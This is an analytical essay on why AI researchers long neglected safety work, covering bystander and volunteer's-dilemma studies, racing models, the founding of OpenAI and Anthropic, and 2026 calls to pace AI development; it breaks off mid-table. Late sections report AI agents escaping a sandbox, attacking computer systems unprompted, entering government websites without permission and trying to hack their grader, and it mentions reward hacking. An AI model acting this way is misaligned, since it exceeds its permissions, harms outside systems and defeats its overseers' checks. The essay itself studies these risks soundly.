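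Alexander argued that people worried about AI and sceptics disagreed less about dates than was commonly thought. In one survey, the average researcher gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom, who were both worried about AI, expected it significantly later. Yann LeCun, a leading sceptic, agreed that people should design precautions, but thought they had "quite a bit of time". Alexander thought the main disagreement was over how much warning people would get. If AI improves gradually, people can deal with each danger as it appears, but if it improves very suddenly, they will need to have done the work already.

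### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of leading researchers on the long-term future of AI. He asked them to consider both what AI might achieve and when, including the possibility that machines would match or surpass people, and what problems this would cause for society. One subgroup looked at the pace of progress and long-term control, another at disruptions likely to come sooner, and a third at ethical and legal questions. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on precautions for genetic engineering in 1975.

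In an interim report that August, the panel's chairs wrote that members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. Members still thought more research on understanding and verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable. Some wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion more carefully, so that they could study how likely it was. The panel also suggested telling the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely.

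David McAllester, who chaired the work on long-term control, was much less sceptical. According to an account that Alexander quotes, McAllester said that computers might outthink people within the next couple of decades and would definitely do so eventually. He also called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario". But he expected the first stages of AGI to be safe and to make an excellent test bed for ways of controlling later machines, so he thought people would have time to think about the dangerous stages.

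McAllester's reasoning has held up fairly well so far. Safety researchers now do much of their work on models that are capable enough to misbehave in ways worth studying but too weak to do irreparable harm. But his plan works only if enough people do the research during the safe period and can tell when it is ending.

Horvitz told an interviewer that expecting a virtual receptionist to take over the world was like expecting a kite to evolve into a 747. But he also said that the stakes were high enough to justify time and effort even if the chance was small.

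Little research on control seems to have come directly out of the panel. Its main successor was Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which began at the end of 2014 with funding from Horvitz and his wife. The study's first report, in 2016, found no cause to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The kind of research the panel had called valuable got its first large round of grants, funded by Musk, in July 2015, almost six years after the interim report.

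If members thought a loss of control was very unlikely, this modest response is roughly what one would expect. It is harder to defend for those who agreed with McAllester about the date, because research that takes decades to mature would have had to start soon.

### After the problems became concrete

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four other researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They took a worry that many of their colleagues found vague and divided it into five problems, which they illustrated with a cleaning robot:

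- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: a robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to learn which objects to throw away without asking its owner about each one.
- Safe exploration: it should try out ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Changed surroundings: what it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

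A doctoral student could test ideas about any of these problems on the small learning systems of the time. By the end of 2017, DeepMind's safety researchers had already built simple test environments for several of them, and researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI had published a method for learning from human preferences.

Three years after the list appeared, safety made up only 0.3% of the papers at the three conferences. A looser definition of safety would give a higher figure, because many researchers were already studying how to make systems cope with unfamiliar inputs, often with no thought of advanced AI. Research fields also take time to grow. Even so, if a lack of workable problems had been the main obstacle, more researchers should have moved into safety by 2019.

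Most of the growth in safety papers and staff came in the 2020s. By then researchers also had capable language models to experiment on, and the field had more money and jobs, so the effect of better-defined problems is hard to isolate. The response to Musk's grants suggests that money mattered at least as much as better-defined problems, since nearly 300 teams had proposed projects a year before *Concrete Problems* came out. Capable models probably mattered too, because it is much easier to interest people in reward hacking when they have seen it happen in a useful program.

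By 2025 researchers had a very long list to choose from. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical work on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and asked specialists to rate the ones they knew. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Respondents rated both from 1 to 5, and multiplying the two averages gave the ranking. These areas came top:

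| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| Testing for abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
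| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

The order means very little, because the top area would have fallen out of the top five if one of the three people who rated its importance had given it a 3 instead of a 5.

More importantly, 52 of the 53 respondents gave at least one area 4 or more on both scales. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had published in these areas, only about one in ten replied, and specialists rarely think their own subject is hopeless. Still, these are the people most likely to know whether the work is making progress, and nearly all of them could name a useful way to spend a fairly small sum.

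The top of the list also gives some support to people who had wanted to wait. Nobody in 2009 could have tested a language model for scheming or monitored an AI agent that writes software, because neither existed.

But most of these areas involve finding out what a model can do or detecting misbehaviour. Respondents rated eight other areas as highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Some were security engineering, such as protecting the files that contain a trained model. The others involved understanding models more deeply, including how to extract information that a model contains when its answers might not reflect it. These probably need larger programmes lasting many years. Researchers in 2025 had useful work to do, even if they could still say that nobody had a good approach to the hardest parts of alignment.

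## Leaving the work to others

A researcher who fears advanced AI and knows of useful safety work still has to decide whether to do it personally. Thousands of other people could do it instead, and some would be better at it. Psychologists have studied how people behave in this position, and economists have worked out how they would behave if they were rational.

### The seizure experiment

In 1964 The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched a man murder Kitty Genovese without calling the police. Later research questioned that account, but the report prompted two psychologists to test whether people are less likely to help when others are present.

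Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put each student alone in a room to talk over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings. One recorded speaker said he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to choke and beg for help. The student could not find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters timed how long each student took to leave the room and report the seizure.

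| Other people the student thought could hear | Students tested | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report | Chance that someone reports, if all behave alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column follows from the third. If each of five people has a 31% chance of reporting the fit, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. So each student was much less likely to help when they thought others were listening, but by the end of the fit a real victim would have been about as likely to get help with five bystanders as with one. The help would have come later, though. Darley and Latané calculated that 45 seconds into the fit, the chance that someone had helped was about 50% with one bystander and zero with five.

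They suggested that bystanders share the responsibility and any blame, and can tell themselves that somebody else is already acting. Students who stayed in their rooms often had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they were not indifferent. Afterwards, students in the larger groups said that the other listeners had not affected what they did. They were wrong, at least on average, so an AI researcher who sincerely gives another reason for not working on safety may also be leaving it to others without noticing.

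The experiment used only 52 students in these three conditions, but the basic finding has held up. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found a modest overall effect of 0.35 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who is alone would be more helpful than a random person with others around about 60% of the time.

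The effect was weaker when the bystanders were not strangers and when people saw the emergency as dangerous. AI researchers know many of their colleagues, which might make them leave less to others than the students did. The extreme danger of AI may make less difference, because Fischer and colleagues think danger helps by making people recognise an emergency faster, and AI risk is very hard to recognise as an emergency. Of 65 students who filled in a checklist after the seizure experiment, 26 had thought that they didn't know exactly what was happening, 20 that it might be a fake, and 18 that they didn't know what to do. AI researchers have given much the same reasons for doing nothing about AI risk.

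### Fights caught on camera

Outside the laboratory, somebody usually helps. In *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. In 91% of them, at least one bystander tried to calm things down or help the victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four stepped in. Each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would help by about 10%.

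This is consistent with Darley and Latané, because a crowd can make each person less likely to help and still make it more likely that somebody will. The footage also doesn't show what any of these people would have done alone. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a 2025 review, cites a related study in which the danger of an incident didn't affect how likely bystanders were to intervene.

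If AI researchers had behaved like these bystanders, nearly a quarter would have done something about safety, but in 2019 safety made up 0.3% of papers at the leading conferences. The comparison is a bit unfair, because changing research fields takes far longer than pulling two people apart. But unlike the students with the intercom, researchers could see what everyone else was doing, and anyone who read the 2019 conference programmes would have known that hardly anyone was working on safety.

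### The volunteer's dilemma

People can leave work to each other even if they aren't confused about anything. Diekmann (1985) showed this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* with a simple game that he linked to Darley and Latané's work. Each of n people can volunteer at a cost c. If at least one of them volunteers, everyone gets a benefit b, which is larger than c. If nobody volunteers, nobody gets anything.

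The best outcome for the group is for exactly one person to pay, but nobody has a way to decide who. Suppose that everyone therefore follows the same strategy and abstains with probability q. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, gives the derivation. A person who pays is certain to end up with b − c. A person who abstains gets b unless all n − 1 others abstain too, so their expected gain is b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). People will choose at random only if the two options are equally good:

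b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹)

qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b

q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that nobody pays is qⁿ, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the results are:

| People in the group | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts | Average number who act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% | 1.6 |

A larger group does no more work than a smaller one, and is more likely to do none at all. As people join, each person's effort falls just enough to cancel out the extra help. Nobody gains from the others being there either, because each person's expected gain is still b − c, which is what they would get by doing the job themselves.

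In experiments, people in large groups volunteer more often than the theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once, for a benefit of €10. When volunteering cost €5, 31% volunteered in groups of three and 21% in a group of 103, where the theory predicts less than 1%. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. Groups of three did worst, and when volunteering cost €8, only 41% of them had a volunteer. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but that larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer.

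In both the experiments and the camera footage, somebody in a large group nearly always acts. AI safety also had volunteers, such as Donald Michie in the 1970s and the Singularity Institute from the early 2000s. Diffusion of responsibility could therefore explain why so few people did safety work, but it would be a poor explanation for a total absence of it.

### When one volunteer is not enough

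AI safety differs from Diekmann's game because one person can't do the whole job. Suppose that 1,000 researchers could contribute, and a safety programme succeeds only if at least 100 of them do. One researcher's contribution then makes a difference only if exactly 99 of the other 999 contribute. If they all decide independently and with the same probability, the chance that exactly 99 contribute is at most about 4%. So if contributing means giving up more than about 4% of what a researcher would personally gain from success, they have no selfish reason to do it, although all 1,000 would be better off if everyone contributed.

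The calculation changes if 100 particular people agree to do the work, because each knows that the programme will fail if they drop out. Michie needed this kind of agreement but never got it, since he could not hold a meeting by himself. As long as his colleagues stayed away, each had a fairly good reason to continue doing so.

Once a field exists, a shortage of researchers becomes a reason to join it. If progress grows with the square root of the number of researchers, one more person adds about ten times as much to a field of 100 as to a field of 10,000. This model probably describes AI safety since about 2015 better than the 100-person threshold does, because a newcomer could build on published work and join an existing group. If so, a researcher who reasoned carefully would have seen everyone else's inaction as a reason to work on safety.

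The benefit of safety work is also uncertain. If the group of ten in Diekmann's game has only a 25% chance of being able to solve the problem, whoever tries, the expected benefit falls to a quarter. The cost of volunteering then rises from 20% to 80% of the expected benefit, and the chance that nobody acts rises from 17% to 78%. If the chance of success is below 20%, nobody should volunteer. Doubt about whether the work is useful and the temptation to leave it to others therefore reinforce each other.

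All these calculations assume that people care only about their own share of the benefit. Many of Kopányi-Peuker's volunteers evidently cared about more than that, and so do most people who work on AI safety.

Diffusion of responsibility also explains change poorly. AI research grew between 2019 and 2026, so each researcher had many more people to leave the work to, but safety's share of conference papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. Something else must have outweighed the effect of having more researchers, most likely new funding and more capable models.

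### What researchers want society to do

The share of AI researchers who wanted safety research to have more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. Grace and colleagues report 68% for the summer of 2022, so most of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Only 167 people answered in 2016, compared with 1,329 in 2023, so the size of the rise is uncertain by several points, but the direction is clear. The rise is more striking because respondents were comparing the ideal with the present, and safety research had grown since 2016.

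Survey respondents said how much priority society should give to AI safety research compared with the present. A respondent can answer "much more" without giving up anything, because society includes governments, charities and everyone else in the field. The answers show what researchers would like to happen, but not whether they think any of it is their job.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring the gap between support and work. In September and October 2019, they surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. They defined AI safety broadly, including work to make systems more robust and trustworthy. Only 3% of respondents had never heard of it, and 68% wanted it to have higher priority. But only 15% called themselves "very familiar", the answer for people who had worked on the topic.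 If the same people answered both questions, at least 53% wanted safety to have higher priority but had not worked on it.

Even 15% sounds high for a year in which 0.3% of papers were about safety. The broad definition of safety probably explains most of the gap, since someone who had made an image classifier more accurate on blurry photographs could reasonably say they had worked on safety.

These researchers were willing to take a stand on some issues. Zhang and colleagues asked those who opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organisation took it up. Three quarters said they would avoid the work, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Some were surely overstating what they would do, but thousands of Google employees had signed a petition against a military contract the year before, and Google did not renew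 it. Researchers can leave safety research to someone else, but they have to decide for themselves whether to refuse when an employer asks them to build a weapon.

Hardly anyone has asked researchers whether they would do safety work themselves. The best evidence comes from interviews in early 2022 with 97 AI researchers, most of them chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to the same two conferences. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested, far below the roughly 70% who want society to do more. Even 24% may be too high, because it is awkward to tell an interviewer who clearly cares about a problem that you don't want to work on it. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights*, which reviews several surveys, found more sympathy for alignment research among people with five years' experience or less, though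 people who sympathize with the research may not be willing to do it.

The 70% who wanted more safety research were not hypocrites for continuing with other work. Safety made up 1.5% of conference papers in 2023. If that share had doubled, 97% of papers would still have been about something else, so nearly all of these researchers could have been right not to switch. But the few who ought to have switched could make the same argument. Enough researchers were interested in safety for the field to grow. If a tenth of the 24% had moved, that would have been 2.4% of researchers, more than enough to double the field.

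More than three quarters of the respondents in Field's smaller survey thought that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most of these respondents were technical AI researchers. They seem to have accepted that their field had some responsibility for addressing these risks without concluding that they had to do so personally.

### Safety teams inside companies

An AI company can avoid the volunteer's dilemma by paying particular people to work on safety. Their colleagues may then stop thinking about safety. An engineer who notices something odd in a test might assume that the safety team has already seen it, and a manager with a deadline might treat the team's existence as proof that the model is safe.

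Experiments on ordinary work give only partial support to this worry. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour market to check internet comments for hate speech. Each worker rated 30 comments for €0.90. The researchers then told workers that their team needed one volunteer to rate 30 more, and that everyone on the team would get another €0.90 if anyone agreed. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members.

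About 93% of the workers could recall the size of their team afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked it. The usefulness of the ratings for research on hate speech seems to have been what mattered. When Hillenbrand and colleagues told other workers that the extra ratings served no further purpose, people in larger teams volunteered less. This is encouraging for AI safety, which most people who take the danger seriously would consider very meaningful work. But rating 30 comments takes minutes, and no team had a member whose job was to do it.

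Workers were also more likely to volunteer if they thought somebody else on the team would. This is the opposite of what a selfish player should do in Diekmann's game. It may mean that people like to do their part when others do theirs, in which case a visible safety team could encourage its colleagues to work on safety too. Or people who have decided to volunteer may assume that others will too.

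One version of Darley and Latané's seizure experiment was a little closer to the case of a safety team, because the other listener said he was a premedical student who sometimes worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five students in this group reported the seizure. Five people are too few to prove much, and Darley and Latané pointed out that anyone can walk down a corridor and find the experimenter. People might leave more to an expert if the task needed expertise.

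### The case for specialists

The best argument for a separate safety team is that much safety research needs expertise. Suppose a company with 100 engineers wants to spend 5% of their time on safety. It can have five engineers work on it full time, or have all 100 spend two hours a week on it. If learning the subject takes six months of full-time study, training five specialists takes two and a half working years in total, while training everyone takes fifty. At two hours a week, each engineer would also need about ten years to finish learning. Engineers can therefore reasonably leave alignment research to specialists, just as they leave the accounts to accountants.

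The argument works only for tasks that specialists can do without everyone else. A hospital employs experts in infection control, but its surgeons still have to wash their own hands. A small team in an AI company can study how to supervise a very capable model, but it can't report every strange result that other people see, or postpone a release without the authority to do so. Even OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had expert researchers, depended on executives with other priorities for its computing power.

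OpenAI told US senators that its safety work happened everywhere in the company. This may work better than a single team if every group has its own safety staff and a duty to listen to them. But if no specific person is responsible for safety, employees may each leave it to others, as many participants did in the seizure experiment when they believed other people could also hear.

A safety team could be small because of either efficient specialisation or neglect, so how other employees behave would be much better evidence than staff numbers. If specialisation is working, they should report at least as many problems after a safety team arrives as before, since they now know whom to tell, but they should report fewer if they assume the team will handle everything. A company that gives safety teams to some product groups earlier than others could compare reports between the groups, provided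 that it also counted how many problems there were to find.

A company could also run an experiment in which managers plant the same faults in test results for two random groups of engineers, tell only one group that a safety team will check the results later, and count how many faults each group reports. Some difference would be acceptable if the safety team caught everything the engineers let through. The company should worry if the total number of faults caught went down.

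Changes in a safety team's power would also help show whether a company relies on its specialists. A company that does can be expected to let them delay a release, and to follow their advice fairly often even when it is expensive. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team and moved about 25 people into other groups, which gave it a chance to learn how a separate safety team affects other staff. If their new colleagues began to raise more safety concerns, having a separate team may have kept them from doing so earlier. OpenAI does not seem to have published anything that would let outsiders check.

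## Building first because others would

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did not leave the work to others. They expected powerful AI, feared what it might do and spent years on it, but most of the effort went into building it. Their reason was that somebody else would otherwise build it first, and would do it worse. The argument has four premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not we build it.
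2. It matters who builds it.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
4. Safety research needs the best models.

Someone who accepts all four can expect powerful AI soon, take the danger seriously and conclude that starting an AI company is the most useful thing to do.

### OpenAI's founding emails

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". This email opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit and by OpenAI. Altman went on to suggest a "Manhattan Project for AI", in a passage reproduced in Internal Tech Emails'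 *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He thought they could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field, pay them like start-up staff, and have a nonprofit hold the technology for the world.

A month later Altman proposed that the mission be to create the first general AI, with safety as a first-class requirement. He saw safety largely as a question of who held power, and wanted AI to strengthen individuals so that no single company would control the future.

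Musk was particularly worried about DeepMind. In an email quoted in Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he wrote, "If they win, it will be really bad news", and complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever reminded Musk that he had feared Demis Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship". They objected that the control Musk wanted over OpenAI could let him do the same.

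The founders wrote these emails privately, and the public has seen only a selection. OpenAI published some of them to show that Musk had questioned its nonprofit structure from the start. In November 2015 he suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it. OpenAI says it thought a nonprofit was right at the time but later realised it needed a structure that could attract more capital. A laboratory that only studied safety would have needed much less capital.

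### Is it coming anyway?

Altman was right that he could not have stopped AI by staying out of it, since Google already owned DeepMind. But each time somebody builds AI for this reason, it becomes even less likely that anyone else could stop it by staying out. Altman and Musk founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, some of OpenAI's senior staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk later founded xAI. Each new company raised money, trained researchers and gave its rivals a reason to hurry.

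Even if AI is coming eventually, an extra competitor can do harm by making it arrive sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. A founder can reply that one more company hardly matters when there are already several. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds that refusing to build might put AI in the hands of authoritarian powers.

Suppose a new company has a 20% chance of being the one that builds the decisive system. If it does, its care lowers the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The expected benefit of founding it is then:

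0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points

The company is still worth founding if its entry speeds up the race enough to add 1 point to the risk, whoever wins, but founding it makes things worse if the increase is 3 points. Nobody can measure well how much its entry would add to the risk or how much its winning would reduce it, and founders are likely to overestimate both their chance of winning and how careful they would be.

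### Does it matter who builds it?

Dario Amodei has said he founded Anthropic partly because others would build powerful AI anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small".

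He published this account about six years after founding Anthropic and eleven days after its shares began trading, so it is weaker evidence of his motives than a letter from the time would be. But he was already working on AI safety in 2016, when he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, well before he founded the company.

If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, though, a careful company may cause the same disaster as a careless one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align one. Lifland, a member of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems,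 but considers Anthropic's standards far too low for the systems that come next.

Even if this objection is right, a weaker version of the premise holds, because a careful builder might recognise that it doesn't know how to continue safely, and stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The value of that statement depends on whether a company that has raised billions of dollars would be willing to come to that conclusion.

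### Would they be more careful?

OpenAI's founders thought they would be more responsible than Google, and Anthropic's founders thought they would be more responsible than OpenAI. If four companies each believe they are the most careful, at least three are wrong. A company may also become less careful after it enters the race. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

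Amodei replies that a careful company can also improve its rivals. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Rivals can use the safety techniques the company publishes, and they copy its good practices to compete for the talented people those practices attract. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few candidates have done so, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

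This could well happen, since AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and Mowshowitz points out that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Companies are also most likely to copy practices that require little sacrifice.

His larger objection is that rivals copy a company's speed as well as its safety practices. Amodei partly agrees, writing that the Race to the Top works better for the leading company and that leading also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works to some extent for companies that are behind, which weakens the case for leading.

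### Does safety research need the best models?

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Researchers can't study how a model deceives its supervisors until some model can deceive them, and a company that trains such a model can study it first.

Amodei's September essay makes this premise harder to apply to the past. He argues that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about alignment from such weak models. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, safety researchers gained fairly little from access to the best models during Anthropic's first years, when the company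 was already helping to speed up the race.

Amodei could answer that a company can't reach the frontier in 2026 without having built up staff, chips and revenue earlier. He may also underrate the old models. For example, developers still train chatbots partly with the 2017 method of learning from human preferences.

Outsiders can also study a frontier model if its developer gives them access. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who belong to an independent organisation but have roughly the same access as employees. This arrangement doesn't require safety researchers to found another competitor.

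### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out what happens when several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Their model has four main parts:

- Each team has a certain ability, here a number from 0 to 1.
- Each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins.
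- A team's speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins.
- A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing.

Suppose two teams have abilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and both have an enmity of 0.6. If the stronger team takes every precaution, a safety level of 1, its speed is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The weaker team can beat that with any safety level below 0.7. It takes the risk because winning with a safety level just under 0.7 gets it almost 0.7, whereas letting its careful rival win gets it only 0.4.

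The stronger team can see this coming. It lowers its own safety level, s, until the weaker team no longer gains by overtaking:

Weaker team overtakes: s − 0.3

Weaker team lets its rival win: 0.4s

These are equal when s is 0.5. The stronger team then wins, but with a 50% chance of disaster, so on average it gets 0.5 and the weaker team gets 0.2. If both had taken every precaution, the stronger team would still have won, getting 1, and the weaker team would have got 0.4. The race leaves both teams worse off, and neither can safely slow down alone.

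In the two-team case, the winner's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead in ability | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 83% |

More teams can also make the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, and enmity is again 0.6, the chance of disaster is 17% with two teams, 44% with three and 67% with five. Each team is less likely to win as rivals join, so it gives up more safety for speed.

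Teams' knowledge of each other's abilities can also make disaster more likely, because teams that discover they are almost level have a strong reason to cut corners. With two teams, the average chance of disaster over all possible pairs is 48% when they know both abilities and 17% when they know neither.

The model partly supports the case for having a careful company lead, because a team with a large lead can take precautions without falling behind. But a new company can also add a competitor and shrink another company's lead. Distrust matters as much as the lead does, and OpenAI's founders seem to have strongly distrusted DeepMind, which they wrote about as a possible dictatorship.

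Real AI companies differ somewhat from the teams in this model. They release many AI systems, so they can learn from a small accident before a large one, and customers will pay for some kinds of safety. The model also has only one winner and no government. Its teams can't sign a contract, although both would benefit from an enforceable one.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter offered a partial remedy by promising to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that was close to AGI. OpenAI wrote that the details would depend on the case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". If rivals believed it, such a promise would leave one fewer team competing near the end of the race, when cutting corners is most tempting.

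But this promise constrained OpenAI very little, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough to building AGI. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected very powerful AI in less than two years, and OpenAI did not stop competing with it. Perhaps OpenAI thought that Anthropic was overconfident, that its own models were ahead, or that such systems would still fall short of AGI.

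According to the notes for 80,000 Hours' episode *OpenAI*, the company's later restructuring preserved its charter, including its promise to step aside. But index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that OpenAI left this promise out of the new guiding principles it published in April 2026.

### Support for joint limits

If competition is what keeps AI companies from slowing down, the people building AI should welcome a limit that binds everyone, and in 2026 many of them did.

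On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter to the US government. It had 1,134 signatories when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and later 1,386. The signatories warned that automated AI research might soon speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

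The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Most probably did not work on safety, since there were more than three times as many signatories as safety staff in Olson's count at four leading companies. But they signed a request for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown, and an employee took little risk by agreeing publicly with senior colleagues. Sutskever warned in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that the idea would work only internationally and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

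Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development around the summer and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to. The agents had also tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

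*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. The competition explanation predicts this, though such support is easy to give until somebody is about to enforce a limit. Musk had also signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause, and he founded xAI that same year.

Amodei also has reasons besides competition for refusing to stop. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. A global agreement that everyone could enforce would address only the first reason. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the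 talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

### The delays of 2026

The companies also slowed some of their work before any joint limit existed. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after revealing that its agents had, among other things, entered government websites without permission. It then delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

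OpenAI could not have done this if competition had left it no choice. But it had just had serious incidents, and releasing an unreliable agent could have driven away customers or led regulators to intervene.

Anthropic's delay is a better test, because Amodei said that no incident had caused it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

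The six-week delay may have had very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The AI Futures Project's model gives a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay and use the better methods when training starts, and other companies do not have to wait.

Amodei also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. He called this an experiment and suggested that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so its figures are not independent of Lifland's.

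| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
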